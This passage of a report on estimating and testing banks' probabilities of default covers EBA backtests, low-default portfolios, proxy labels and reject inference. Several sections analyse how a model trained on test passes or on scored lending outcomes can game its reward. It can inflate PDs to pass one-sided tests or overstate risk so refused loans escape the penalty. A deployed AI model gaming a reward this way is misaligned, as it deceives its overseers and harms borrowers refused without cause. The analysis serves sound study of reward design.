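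The PDs that banks use for capital are closer to through-the-cycle, but not purely so. Each grade has a long-run PD, but the Basel rules allow borrowers to move between grades over the business cycle. In a recession, a bank may downgrade a company and so raise its PD from 1% to 3%, while the PDs of the two grades stay the same.

Banks also keep separate PDs for their accounts, where the international standard IFRS 9 requires them to provide for expected losses under current and forecast conditions. The European Banking Authority's latest benchmarking report (EBA, 2026) gives both kinds. Among banks using the advanced IRB approach, the median capital PD for companies that are not small or medium-sized was 1.73%. The median accounting PD was 0.78% for loans whose risk had not risen significantly since the bank made them, and 3.53% for those whose risk had. These figures show that a bank can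 use one PD for forecasting and another for capital, but they don't measure the effect of the economic cycle because they cover different groups of loans.

### A backtest of European banks

Banks and supervisors rarely publish the results of their tests. Casellina and colleagues, who are EBA staff but were not writing on its behalf, used the EBA's confidential data to test PDs for loans to small and medium-sized companies across the European Union. The data cover 45 banks from 2017 to 2024 and contain 2,250 yearly results for individual grades.

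With the ordinary binomial test at the 5% level, 301 of the 2,250 results were failures. The grades that failed held 16.7% of total exposure, the amount borrowers would owe if they defaulted. This share was above 20% in each of the first three years and 12.1% in 2024. Casellina and colleagues attribute the decline to better data and larger margins of conservatism.

Many of these failures could be false alarms caused by correlation, so Casellina and colleagues repeated the test with limits that allow for asset correlation and for economic conditions that persist from one year to the next. The table shows the share of exposure in failing grades.

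| Asset correlation | Persistence 40% | Persistence 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

Casellina and colleagues describe the results of 2.9% to 3.5% as more realistic, because other research has often put persistence at around 80%. Relying on those results probably makes the banks look slightly too good. In most versions of the one-factor model, persistence affects how one year relates to the next but doesn't change the spread of a single year's default rate. In their version, which they chose to show how far the binomial test can mislead, it also widens that spread. With persistence of 80%, an asset correlation of 5% gives the same single-year spread as a correlation of about 13% in the usual version, and a correlation of 10% gives the same spread as about 24%. With the persistence of about 40% seen in their own data, the range is 3.5% to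 5.5%.

The system-wide result is reassuring under any of these assumptions. With 80% persistence and an asset correlation of 5%, 83 of the 2,250 results (3.7%) were failures, compared with the 5% expected by chance if every PD were exactly right. But most banks add a margin to their PDs, so their grades should fail less than 5% of the time, and the system-wide failure rate can be low even if some banks' PDs are much too low.

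At one bank, grades holding more than half of the exposure failed the binomial test in every year from 2018 to 2024. Default rates across the sample were lower in all those years than in 2017, so a general recession can't explain the failures, although a local one might. Of the banks with failures in at least five years, almost 85% also had failures in 2024. Repeated failures are better evidence that a bank's default probabilities are too low than any single bad year.

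Counting failures also doesn't measure how large the errors are. In 2023, one grade with 9,493 borrowers and a PD of 1.54% had 166 defaults, a rate of 1.75%. It failed the test, so its €29 billion of loans counted as failing exposure. The grade would have passed with a PD 0.036 percentage points higher, and the share of failing exposure that year would have been 13.5% instead of 17.2%.

Casellina and colleagues also raised each default probability that failed a test to the lowest value that would pass, and measured the effect on the Tier 1 ratio, which compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. The ratio, 15.7% across the sample, would fall by 0.10 percentage points under the binomial test and by 0.04 under the test with 5% asset correlation and 80% persistence. Most of the failures therefore matter little to the safety of the system, though at one bank the average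 effect was almost 1.4 percentage points.

Testing several years together gives more evidence about a long-run PD. The EBA reports a suggestion to test both the full history and shorter periods, such as the latest one, three or five years. Casellina and colleagues tried a test that uses only the second-highest default rate in eight years, so that one exceptional year can't make a PD fail. With an asset correlation of 5%, a PD of 1% fails if that rate exceeds 2.27%. Grades accounting for 16.1% of exposure failed. That share is probably too high, because the test allows for asset correlation but not for persistence. In simulations with persistence of 40%, the test rejected about 11% of correct PDs instead of 5%.

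### Why supervisors want PDs above default rates

Banks' PDs are mostly higher than the default rates that follow. In the data on small and medium-sized companies, the average PD was 1.5 times the average default rate, and the ratio was at least 1.2 every year. The EBA compared PDs with default rates averaged over ten years, which is fairer because PDs are long-run measures, and found that the average PD was higher in every class of loan. But banks with similar default rates often reported very different PDs. The EBA plans to investigate whether these differences come from the length of the banks' records, their margins of conservatism or their methods.

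The gap between estimated default probabilities and observed default rates is largest where defaults are rarest. Global Credit Data's *PD and Default Rate Report 2026* compares the two for loans to banks and other financial institutions, using 2007–2024 records from more than 50 lenders.

| Borrowers | Through-the-cycle PD | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Below investment grade | 2.81% | 0.43% |

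Global Credit Data concludes that lenders model this risk conservatively. A PD 6.5 times the default rate is hard to explain any other way, but these figures shouldn't be generalized to all lending. Financial institutions default rarely, so lenders have little data and add large margins. Government rescues during the financial crisis may also have prevented defaults, which lenders would be unwise to rule out in the next crisis.

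Supervisors have several reasons to accept such a gap. The Basel rules justify the margin on the grounds that estimates contain unpredictable errors and that banks might otherwise be too optimistic. Underestimating a PD can also do more harm than overestimating it. If a PD is too high, the bank holds more capital than it needs and may lend less or charge more. If it is too low, the bank may not survive a recession, and the cost can fall on depositors and taxpayers. Casellina and colleagues add that one bank's spare capital can't cover another's losses, so estimates that are cautious on average across the system don't protect customers of the least cautious bank.

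Banks also use long-run PDs because the capital formula already allows for a severe downturn. It puts the bank's PD into the one-factor model and requires enough capital for a year so bad that it comes once in 1,000. In the earlier example, it turns a PD of 1% into a default rate of 9%. A bank that entered a recession PD of 3.1% would count the downturn twice. Its capital requirement would also jump just when losses had reduced its capital and investors were least willing to provide more, which could force it to cut lending.

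Casellina and colleagues note that overestimated PDs can reduce a bank's profits and its ability to finance the economy, and that false alarms lead to needless changes in models. Their tests are nevertheless one-sided, because supervisors are mainly concerned about PDs that are too low.

### Passing a test as a reward

The Jeffreys test's one-sidedness is enough to rule out using a pass as a training reward. If 10 of 1,000 borrowers default and the model gives them all the same PD, any PD from about 0.58% to 100% passes at the 5% level. The number of defaults isn't known in advance, so the safest way to pass is to report a very high PD. Using the p-value as the reward makes this incentive even stronger, because the p-value keeps rising with the PD until it reaches 1.

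A two-sided test would stop this, but it wouldn't make the reward proper. With 10 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, a two-sided Jeffreys test passes every PD between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If all the model's answers lie in that range, they earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them.

When defaults are correlated, most years have a default rate below the long-run average, so a PD set below that average can pass a two-sided test more often than the true PD. With an asset correlation of 0.12 and a true long-run PD of 1%, the PD most likely to pass in a very large portfolio is about 0.4%. By contrast, the Brier score, averaged over many years, is best when the reported PD is 1%, because a rare year with many defaults counts in proportion to the number of defaults.

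A test of the whole portfolio also can't teach a model to separate safer from riskier borrowers. In the mixed pool of 2% and 6% borrowers, a model that reports 4% for everyone will usually pass. Testing each grade doesn't help if the model assigns borrowers to grades, since it can put everyone in the same one.

Supervisors close this loophole with other checks. The Basel rules forbid excessive concentration in any grade, and the ECB also requires banks to report the AUC, which measures how well the PDs rank borrowers, and compare it with the AUC from when they developed the model. Adding the AUC to the reward would encourage a model in training to separate borrowers, but a model that multiplied both PDs by ten would keep the same AUC and pass every one-sided test. The checks work reasonably well together in supervision because inflated PDs are expensive for a bank, which must hold more capital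 against them, but a model in training faces no such penalty unless the reward includes one.

A test result also contains much less information than a score, because a test gives one result for all 1,000 borrowers, while a score gives each a separate reward. After a failure, training would discourage all the PDs in the batch, including those that were right or already too high. The whole batch may also come from the same bad year, in which case the failure may not be due to an error in any of the PDs.

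A proper score has the opposite drawback for a bank, because it rewards the best forecast and so training gradually removes any margin of conservatism. Suppose for simplicity that all the borrowers below investment grade in the Global Credit Data table had the same true PD of 0.43%. Reporting 2.81% instead would raise the expected Brier score by 13% and the expected log penalty by 58%. Choosing a different proper score wouldn't give the bank a prudent PD, since none rewards overstating the risk.

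The better solution is to keep the forecast separate from the margin. The bank trains the model with a proper score and treats the result as a point-in-time forecast. It then adjusts the PDs to the long-run default rate of each grade, adds a margin based on the likely error, and applies the floor. The supervisory tests come last, on loans not used in training. If the model fails them, the bank can look for a cause before it changes any PDs. Keeping the margin separate also lets a bank that reports 1.5% show that 1.0% is the long-run estimate and 0.5% is the allowance for error, which it can reduce as its records grow.

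## When defaults are few

Safe borrowers rarely default, so there is little evidence of how safe they are. Guidance in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Credit risk* (2026) describes a low-default portfolio as one with relatively few losses in a bank's own records, but sets no numerical threshold. The borrowers may be very safe, as most governments and banks are, or the portfolio may be small or new. A portfolio with no recent losses can also count as low-default if longer experience suggests that the recent record understates the risk.

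The Committee considers a PD unreliable in such a portfolio if it is calculated only from past losses, and accepts that a backtest may not strongly support the bank's ratings. The bank can still use its own PDs for capital if it makes up for the missing data. To estimate PDs, it can share data with other banks, merge rating grades, use an upper bound or study how borrowers move between grades. To validate its ratings, it can compare them with agency ratings, expert judgement or bond prices, and test the portfolio's average PD instead of each grade's. Several of these remedies could also supply labels for training, but not all of them keep the reward proper.

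### Five years without a default

Suppose a bank has 150 corporate borrowers in each of five years, all with a true PD of 0.2%. That gives 750 yearly outcomes and 1.5 defaults on average. If defaults are independent, the probability of seeing none is 0.998⁷⁵⁰, or about 22%.

After such a record, the highest PD that the bank can't rule out with 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)⁷⁵⁰ = 0.05,

which gives 0.40%. The record fits a PD of almost zero as well as one twice the true figure. In the one-factor model with an asset correlation of 0.12 and independent years, the probability of no defaults rises to about 30% and the upper limit to about 0.6%.

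The table shows the total reward for a model that reports the same PD for all 750 outcomes when nobody defaults.

| Reported PD | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (true) | −0.0030 | −1.50 |
| 0.05% | −0.0002 | −0.38 |
| 0.01% | −0.00001 | −0.08 |

No loan in this record defaulted, so every outcome rewards a lower PD, and further training lowers the reported PDs until they reach the program's minimum. The supervisory Jeffreys test wouldn't reveal the problem, because a PD of 0.01% passes it on all 750 outcomes with a p-value of 30%. If the model also trains on riskier loans, its reported PDs may not fall as far, because defaults by similar companies among those loans push them up.

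The score is still proper because it heavily penalizes low reports when defaults occur, as they do in other records the bank might have had, but the bank has only one record.

### Many loans, few years

A portfolio of thousands of loans can still contain little evidence about its long-run PD. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) lists defaults among companies that Moody's rated investment grade, the safer part of its rating scale. From 1990 to 2010 there were 54 defaults in 53,630 company-years, a rate of 0.10%, and 39 of them came in 2002, 2008 and 2009. There were none from 1992 to 1997, a period with almost 12,000 company-years. If defaults were independent and occurred at the 0.10% rate, the probability of that would be less than 1 in 100,000.

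Training data from 2003 to 2007 would have contained 2 defaults in about 15,200 company-years, a rate of 0.013%. The default rate in the next two years was 0.40%, about thirty times as high.

The one-factor model can express this as an effective sample size. Take two borrowers with a PD of 1%. If they are independent, both default with a probability of 0.010%, but with an asset correlation of 0.12 the probability is 0.0217%. Call this joint probability p₂. The variance of the yearly default rate among n loans, from Tasche's formula for the number of defaults, is

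p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n)(p₂ − p²).

The first term shrinks as the portfolio grows, but the second, which comes from the economy, approaches p₂ − p², or 0.000117 here. The same number of independent loans, m, would give a variance of 0.0099/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = 0.0099 / 0.000117 = 85.

So the bank can learn at most about as much about its long-run PD from one calendar year as from 85 independent loans, however large its portfolio. A portfolio of 1,000 loans already provides the equivalent of 78. A million loans observed over five years are equivalent to about 420 independent loans, of which about four would default.

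Distinguishing a 1% forecast from a 2% forecast with the Brier score took about 2,450 independent loans when the true PD was 1%. At 85 independent loans a year, that would take about 29 years. The table repeats the calculation for a very large portfolio and other correlations, assuming that each year is independent of the last.

| Asset correlation | Independent loans equivalent to one year, PD 1% | Years needed, true PD 1%, wrong report 2% | Years needed, true PD 2%, wrong report 1% |
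|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 244 | 10 | 32 |
| 12% | 85 | 29 | 89 |
| 24% | 31 | 78 | 224 |

These figures are rough, because yearly default rates are far from normally distributed. They are also optimistic, because the bank would need roughly twice as long with the year-to-year correlation of about 40% that Casellina and colleagues found in European data.

The last column matters most to a lender because it shows how long an understated PD can go unnoticed. With a true PD of 2% and an asset correlation of 0.12, the forecaster who reports 1% gets the better Brier score in 52% of years. A reward based on one year's loans would therefore be higher for the wrong forecaster more often than not, although that forecaster scores so poorly in the occasional bad year that its average score is worse.

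Correlation makes the ranking of borrowers less uncertain than the overall level of PDs. In the one-factor model, if two groups have different PDs and the same asset correlation, the riskier group has the higher conditional PD every year. A few years of data on many loans can therefore show which borrowers are riskier, even if the overall level remains uncertain.

### Forecasts that use the state of the economy

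The 29 years apply to forecasters who report the same PD every year. A forecaster who responds to economic news is exposed only to the part of the economy that it couldn't predict. If information available at the time of the forecast explains a share s of the common factor's variation, the correlation that remains is

ρ(1 − s) / (1 − ρs).

If ρ is 0.12 and the information explains half of the variation, the remaining correlation is 0.064. A year in which the correct forecast is 1% then provides as much evidence as about 184 independent loans, instead of 85. If the information explained 90%, the year would provide as much evidence as about 1,000, and with perfect knowledge of the economy every loan would count as an independent observation. A bank with a large portfolio could then detect a doubled PD in a few years or less.

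How much of this gain is achievable depends on the borrowers. Tasche considers it unclear whether a single observable factor can explain all the common risk of corporate borrowers. Banks and public bodies make up many low-default portfolios, and no single observable factor is an obvious candidate for explaining most of their common risk.

The bank could also ask the model for several PDs, such as one for a recession year and one for a normal year, and score only the one for the kind of year that happened. This reward is proper for each conditional PD, and it removes the luck of which kind of year came up. To get an overall PD, the bank then has to supply the probability of a recession. It would have only a handful of recessions to estimate either that probability or the recession PD from.

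### The condition for a substitute label

When there are too few defaults to score a model against, the bank can score it against a substitute for the outcome. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) study how to score forecasts before the outcome is known, for questions such as whether humans will reach Mars by 2030. They prove that the squared error against a substitute is strictly proper exactly when the substitute is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. An unbiased substitute can still be far from that probability in a single case. The default outcome itself is the extreme example, since it is always 0 or 1 but equals the PD on average.

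Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, show that scoring forecasts against a substitute for the outcome leaves the expected difference between two forecasters' scores unchanged if the substitute has the same average as the outcome, given everything known at the time of the forecast. If the substitute also varies less than the outcome, the difference is easier to detect. In one simulation, they compared a correct model of daily market volatility with three poorer ones over 1,000 forecasts. When they scored the forecasts against squared daily returns, the correct model led by about one standard error, which is too little to count as evidence. When they used volatility measured from five-minute returns, it led by 3.5 to 4 standard errors.

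Substitutes can also work for rare events. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, reports an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on people's judgements of low-probability events. Paying people by a proxy score produced more accurate forecasts than asking without payment, and the improvement was similar to that from paying by the Brier score. In lending, the difficulty is finding an unbiased substitute.

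### Upper bounds

In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) replace the observed default rate with the highest PD consistent with the record at a chosen confidence level. Their method assumes only that the bank has ranked its grades correctly.

In their example, grade A has 100 borrowers, grade B has 400 and grade C, the riskiest, has 300, and none of them default. Since A's PD can't be higher than B's or C's, the most cautious assumption for A is that all three are equal. The upper bound p on A's PD therefore uses all 800 borrowers and solves (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰ = 1 − γ, where γ is the confidence level. The bound for B uses the 700 borrowers in B and C, and the bound for C uses only C's 300. The bounds therefore rise from A to C even though no grade has had a default.

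| Bounds at 75% confidence, no defaults | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, independent defaults | 0.17% | 0.20% | 0.46% |
| One year, asset correlation 0.12 | 0.40% | 0.45% | 0.92% |
| Five years, asset correlation 0.12 | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.14% |

The last row also assumes a 30% correlation between one year's economy and the next. Five years without a default lower the bounds to less than a sixth of their one-year values, so a longer history helps much more than a modest increase in the number of borrowers.

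The bound depends heavily on the confidence level. With correlated defaults, the one-year bound for grade A is 0.15% at 50% confidence and 1.31% at 95%. Pluto and Tasche argue for moderate levels but leave the choice open. They also note that when a few defaults occur, every grade's bound exceeds the default rate of the whole portfolio, and they suggest scaling the bounds down.

An upper bound used as a training label is biased by design. The table uses the earlier example of the bank with 750 outcomes and a true PD of 0.2%. For each label, it shows the value after a record with no defaults and the average value over all the records the bank might have had, assuming independent defaults.

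| Label | After no defaults | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Observed default rate | 0% | 0.20% |
| 50% upper bound | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 75% upper bound | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| 95% upper bound | 0.40% | 0.72% |
| Bayesian estimate, uniform prior | 0.13% | 0.33% |

Only the observed default rate is unbiased, but training on it teaches the model to report zero in 22% of cases. A model scored against the 95% upper bound gets the highest reward by reporting that bound, which averages more than three times the true PD, so the reward is proper for the bound but not for the PD. An upper bound is more useful after training, as part of the bank's margin of conservatism.

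### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the bank believes about the PD before seeing its record. Tasche proposes this approach because it avoids having to choose a confidence level. If every PD from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, the estimate after k defaults among n independent borrowers is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One default among 1,000 borrowers gives an estimate of 0.20%, compared with an observed rate of 0.10%. Tasche shows that Pluto and Tasche's bounds for independent defaults are percentiles of a Bayesian distribution with a slightly more cautious prior. With that prior, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 1), which is also about 0.20% in this example.

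The estimate rises sharply when defaults are correlated, and computing it requires numerical integration. With one default among 1,000 borrowers in a single year, the estimate is 1.7% for an asset correlation of 0.18 and 2.7% for 0.24. These figures are high because a good year could produce only one default even if the PD were much larger, and large PDs are plausible under the uniform prior.

A bank can base its prior on data from similar lenders instead of using a uniform prior, whose average PD of 50% is far too high for a safe company. Suppose those data suggest a PD of 0.15%, and the bank gives this as much weight as 2,000 outcomes of its own. That is equivalent to adding 3 defaults among 2,000 borrowers. After 750 outcomes without a default, the estimate is 3/2,750, or 0.11%. The prior keeps the model's estimate above zero, and the bank's own defaults gradually outweigh it.

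Whether this label keeps the reward proper depends on what the bank wants the model to learn. If the prior correctly describes how PDs vary among portfolios like this one, the estimate is the average PD of all portfolios with the same record, and scoring against it is proper for the best forecast given that record. For a particular portfolio with a true PD of 0.2%, the label in this example averages 0.16%, so the model would learn a PD that is somewhat too low. This bias is modest and comes from avoiding a label of zero, but it would be larger for a bank with unusually risky borrowers.

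### Data from other banks

Sharing data between banks adds real defaults and requires no change to the scoring rule. With a proper scoring rule, the model gets the best expected score by reporting the PDs of the borrowers in the shared data. These match the bank's own PDs if borrowers with the same loan file are equally risky at every bank. If another bank screens applicants more strictly or counts defaults differently, the model learns a mixture of the two banks' PDs. Including the lender's identity in the file lets the model separate them, but its estimate of each bank's overall PD level then depends mainly on that bank's few defaults again.

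Pooling data across banks doesn't remove the correlation between defaults if the loans come from the same years and economy. For a PD of 0.2% and an asset correlation of 0.12, one year of data on a bank's 150 borrowers is about as informative as data on 94 independent borrowers. Ten such banks have 1,500 borrowers, equivalent to only about 216 independent ones, and adding more banks can't raise that number above about 252. Data from other countries or earlier decades help more because they include different recessions, although those borrowers may be less similar to the bank's own.

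Even worldwide data include few defaults in the safest grades. *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration* (Tasche, 2012) uses records from the rating agency S&P on 5,860 companies in 2009, a year of many defaults, yet six of the 17 grades had none. Of the 459 companies rated BBB−, 5 defaulted, while none of the 266 in the next riskier grade did. A model trained on the raw default rates by grade would learn that the riskier grade was safe. Tasche therefore fits a smooth curve on which every PD is positive and riskier grades have higher PDs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision suggests a simpler fix, merging neighboring grades, but then a model gets no reward for telling them apart.

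### Rating changes

Downgrades are much more common than defaults, so they give a model more events to learn from, but a model trained on them learns the probability of a downgrade rather than of default. Suppose that within a year 80% of companies that default, and 3% of those that don't, fall to a bank's weakest grade. A company with a PD of 0.2% then has a 3.2% chance of falling to that grade. A model scored on whether it did would report 3.2%, about 16 times the company's PD.

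*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) gives a correction for this kind of label. Let e₀ be the share of non-defaulters wrongly flagged, here 3%, and e₁ the share of defaulters missed, here 20%. Where z is 1 for a downgrade and 0 otherwise, the correction amounts to scoring the forecast against

(z − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

The label is 1.26 after a downgrade and −0.04 otherwise. It averages exactly 0.2%, so the reward is proper for the PD again. But its variance is about 26 times that of the default outcome, because nearly all the downgrades are false alarms. The bank would therefore need about 26 times as many loans as it would if it scored defaults directly. The correction is also sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 3.1% instead of 3%, the label would average 0.33%.

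A better label uses the PD of the grade the borrower moved to. Suppose a safe company has a 2% chance of falling to a weak grade by mid-year, and companies in that grade have a 5% chance of defaulting by year-end. If none of the safe companies that avoid the weak grade default, a safe company's PD for the year is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. The bank can label the companies that fell 5% and the others 0%. This label has the same average as the default outcome and about a twentieth of its variance, so it meets Holzmann and Klar's condition.

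The same idea underlies estimates made by tracking borrowers through successive downgrades to default. Pluto and Tasche point out that such estimates still need some defaults in the weaker grades. Without them, the 5% in the example would be a guess, and if it were twice the true figure, every label would be twice what it should be. The bank's ratings also have to capture everything relevant about a borrower's condition at mid-year. If the model being trained helps assign those ratings, it could raise its reward by leaving borrowers in the grades it forecast.

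### Credit spreads

Bond prices change daily, so they supply a label for every company with traded bonds, even if none default. The credit spread is the extra yearly interest a bond pays over a safe bond. Dividing it by the share of their money that investors lose in a default gives a rough PD. With a spread of 0.9% and a loss of 60%, the implied PD is 1.5% a year.

The default probability implied by a bond's price is usually far too high. Hull, Predescu and White find in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* that for a seven-year A-rated bond, it is almost ten times the historical probability. According to the underlying figures in Ong's *Problems & Solutions*, Moody's estimated that about 0.9% of A-rated companies default within seven years, while bond prices implied 8.6%, or about 0.13% against 1.3% per year. Much of the difference is a risk premium, which investors demand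 because defaults cluster in bad times, when losses hurt most.

Dividing every implied PD by ten wouldn't solve the problem, because the premium changes over time. Berndt, Douglas and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate Credit Risk Premia*, measured the premium by comparing the cost of insurance against default with separate estimates of expected losses. Even relative to those losses, the median premium varied more than tenfold over time and was higher when markets were in distress. *The Relationship between Risk-Neutral and Actual default probabilities* (2016) finds that in Europe the premium rose substantially in the financial crisis and stayed above its earlier level afterwards, especially for high-quality debt. A fixed correction would therefore make the labels too low in calm markets and too high in a crisis, which could lead a lender using the model to cut off sound borrowers.

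Scoring against an uncorrected spread is proper for the PD that bond prices imply. That is a reasonable target for a model that prices bonds, but not for one that estimates how many borrowers will default. To estimate defaults, the bank can put the spread in the loan file and keep actual defaults as the label. The model can then learn how far to discount the spread, but it needs defaults from several markets to learn how that discount changes.

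## When the lending decision determines which outcomes are seen

A lender must make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty, which arises whenever past decisions determine which outcomes the data contain. Its example is bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether the defendant will return for the hearing.

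If the lender based its decisions only on the loan file, approved and refused applicants with the same file are equally risky. A model trained on a proper score can then learn the right PD for any kind of file that the lender sometimes approved, even though the refused applicants' outcomes are missing. It has to extrapolate for other files.

The problem is worse if loan officers also used something the file leaves out, such as an interview. Take 100 applicants with identical files and an average PD of 4%. After the interviews, the officers approve 60 applicants with a PD of 2% and refuse 40 with a PD of 7%. A model trained on the approved loans gets the best score by reporting 2% for this file, however many such loans it trains on. That PD is right if the lender keeps interviewing applicants. If the model replaces the interviews, the true PD is 4%, twice what the model reports.

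### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Credit analysts call attempts to fill this gap reject inference. The methods are hard to test because lenders don't know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain and approved some of them at random. Of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random.

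The researchers trained models on the normal approvals, with various corrections for the 18,047 refused applicants, and tested them on the random approvals.

| Training data | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only | 0.1819 | 0.798 |
| Refused applicants all labeled as defaults | 0.2347 | 0.668 |
| Refused applicants labeled from credit-bureau scores | 0.1860 | 0.798 |
| Approved loans, reweighted to resemble all applicants | 0.1840 | 0.804 |
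| Selected refused applicants labeled by a model | 0.1761 | 0.817 |

The last method, developed by Kozodoi and colleagues, labels only refused applicants who are fairly similar to approved ones and whose outcome a simple model predicts with confidence. It improved the Brier score by only 3%. Correcting the test helped more, because estimates of a model's Brier score from approved loans alone were off by about 0.031, five times the gain from the best training method. Adding refused applicants with outcomes simulated from an earlier model's PDs reduced that error to 0.007. Most banks have far fewer defaults than Monedo, so these figures may not carry over, but a lender that compares models only on loans it approved could easily choose the wrong one.

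A lender usually can't work out the effect of unrecorded information from its own data, because doing so requires a characteristic that predicts default but had no influence on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults. An earlier analysis had used the number of months at the current address because it barely affected approval, but it also barely predicted default. The resulting estimate put a good borrower's odds of approval at 939 times those of a bad borrower with the same recorded characteristics, with a rough 95% range from 1.6 to 630,000.

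None of the bank's 13 characteristics was suitable, nor were any of the six that Bücker checked in 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014. This is to be expected because a lender that builds a good scorecard uses every characteristic that helps predict default, which leaves none for the correction.

### When a refusal escapes the score

The forecasts can also determine which loans are scored. Suppose a lender uses the model to make decisions and keeps training it on the results. The lender refuses any applicant with a stated PD above 5%, and a refused loan gets a reward of zero. For an applicant with a true PD of 4%, reporting 4% gives an expected Brier reward of −0.04 × 0.96, or −0.0384, while reporting 6% gives zero. The model therefore gets a higher reward by overstating the risk, even though the Brier score is proper.

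Refusing a loan scores at least as well as granting it, whatever the borrower would have done, because the Brier reward is never positive. Random variation in outcomes therefore doesn't obscure the incentive to refuse, and training would soon teach the model to refuse everyone. The log score has the same flaw, with an expected reward of −0.168 for the honest report.

Adding a constant to the reward for approved loans makes approval more attractive, but the result depends on the constant. If an applicant's true PD is p and p is above 5%, the best report that still leads to approval is 5%. With a constant b, its expected reward is

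b − (p − 0.05)² − p(1 − p) = b − 0.0025 − 0.9p.

The model approves the applicant whenever this is above zero.

| Constant | What earns the model the most |
|---|---|
| 0 | Refusing everyone |
| 0.04 | Refusing everyone with a PD above 4.2% |
| 0.0475 | Refusing everyone with a PD above 5% |
| 0.1 | Approving PDs up to 10.8%, with a report of 5% for those above 5% |
| 1 | Approving everyone, with a report of 5% for those above 5% |

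The constant 0.0475 works because it equals 0.05 × 0.95, the expected Brier penalty of an honest forecast at the cut-off. It makes the reward proper but not strictly proper, since every report above 5% still receives a reward of zero. The constant must change with the cut-off, so if the lender starts refusing applicants above 3%, it becomes 0.0291. The lender still sees no outcomes for refused applicants, so if the model wrongly gives a group of sound borrowers a PD of 8%, the lender refuses them all and never discovers the mistake.

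*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) analyzes the same incentive in a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert is paid for improving the forecast of whichever project the company chooses. The expert agrees with the wind forecast but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

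Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts for every option can be strictly rewarded only if the decision-maker chooses each option with a probability above zero. A lender that needs accurate default probabilities for applicants it would normally refuse therefore has to approve some of them. Random choice is unnecessary if the decision-maker wants only a recommendation.

### Approving a few applicants at random

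Suppose the lender approves everyone with a stated PD of up to 5% and a random 2% of the rest. It divides each approved loan's score by π, the probability that the lender would approve an applicant with that stated PD. A refused loan still gets zero. If the expected score of a report is S, its expected reward is

π × (S/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = S.

The probability of approval cancels, so reporting a high PD no longer avoids the penalty. For the applicant with a true PD of 4%, reporting 6% now has an expected reward of −0.0388, slightly worse than the −0.0384 for reporting 4%.

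The drawback of this weighting is high variance. Each random approval counts 50 times, so a borrower with a stated PD of 8% who defaults brings a reward of −42. One such loan can outweigh everything else in a training batch. For applicants with a true PD of 8%, the same test as before would need about 1,140 loans to distinguish the honest report from a report of 12% if the lender approved everyone. With 2% approved, it needs about 57,000 applicants, of whom about 1,140 get a loan. If the lender breaks even at a PD of 5%, it loses an average of 3 per 100 lent on those loans.

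Analysts often cap large weights to reduce the variance, but here a cap restores the incentive to overstate the PD. With a maximum weight of 10, the expected reward for reporting 6% in the example is only −0.0078, so the model again gets a higher expected reward by overstating. A better way to limit the weights is to approve more applicants near the cut-off, where mistakes cost the lender little, and fewer of the riskiest ones.

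Weighting works much worse on old loans, because the lender has to estimate the probabilities of approval. In Bücker's data from a German bank, one accepted loan got a weight of 307, and the 4,000 accepted loans were only as informative as 342 equally weighted ones. Some applicants may have had no chance of approval, and weighting can't correct for a group with no loans. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it is rarely reasonable to assume that every case had some chance of being observed.

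### Repayment records from other lenders

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and the original lender can use their repayment records to fill in missing labels without making new loans. But these applicants passed another lender's checks, so they are probably safer than the other refused applicants. They may also have borrowed at a higher rate, which makes default more likely. These two biases work in opposite directions, but the lender has no reason to expect them to cancel. Buying the records is also unrealistic for some lenders, according to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019).

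*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes a limit on how far the odds of default can differ between seen and unseen borrowers with the same file. If 2% of the seen borrowers default and the odds can differ by up to a factor of two in either direction, the PD of the unseen borrowers is between 1.0% and 3.9%. Approving more loans in the same way would not narrow that range.

Mansouri's method prioritizes the outcomes that would narrow the range most for their cost. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%. The method is suited to deciding which records to buy, but the factor of two, or any other limit, has to come from outside the data.

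Unlike lenders, investors can see what happens after they reject an investment, because a share's price is public whether or not they buy it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) measures what happened after a trading program turned down a trade. A training set can therefore include rejected shares, provided that nobody selects the examples by their outcomes.

### When the PD sets the interest rate

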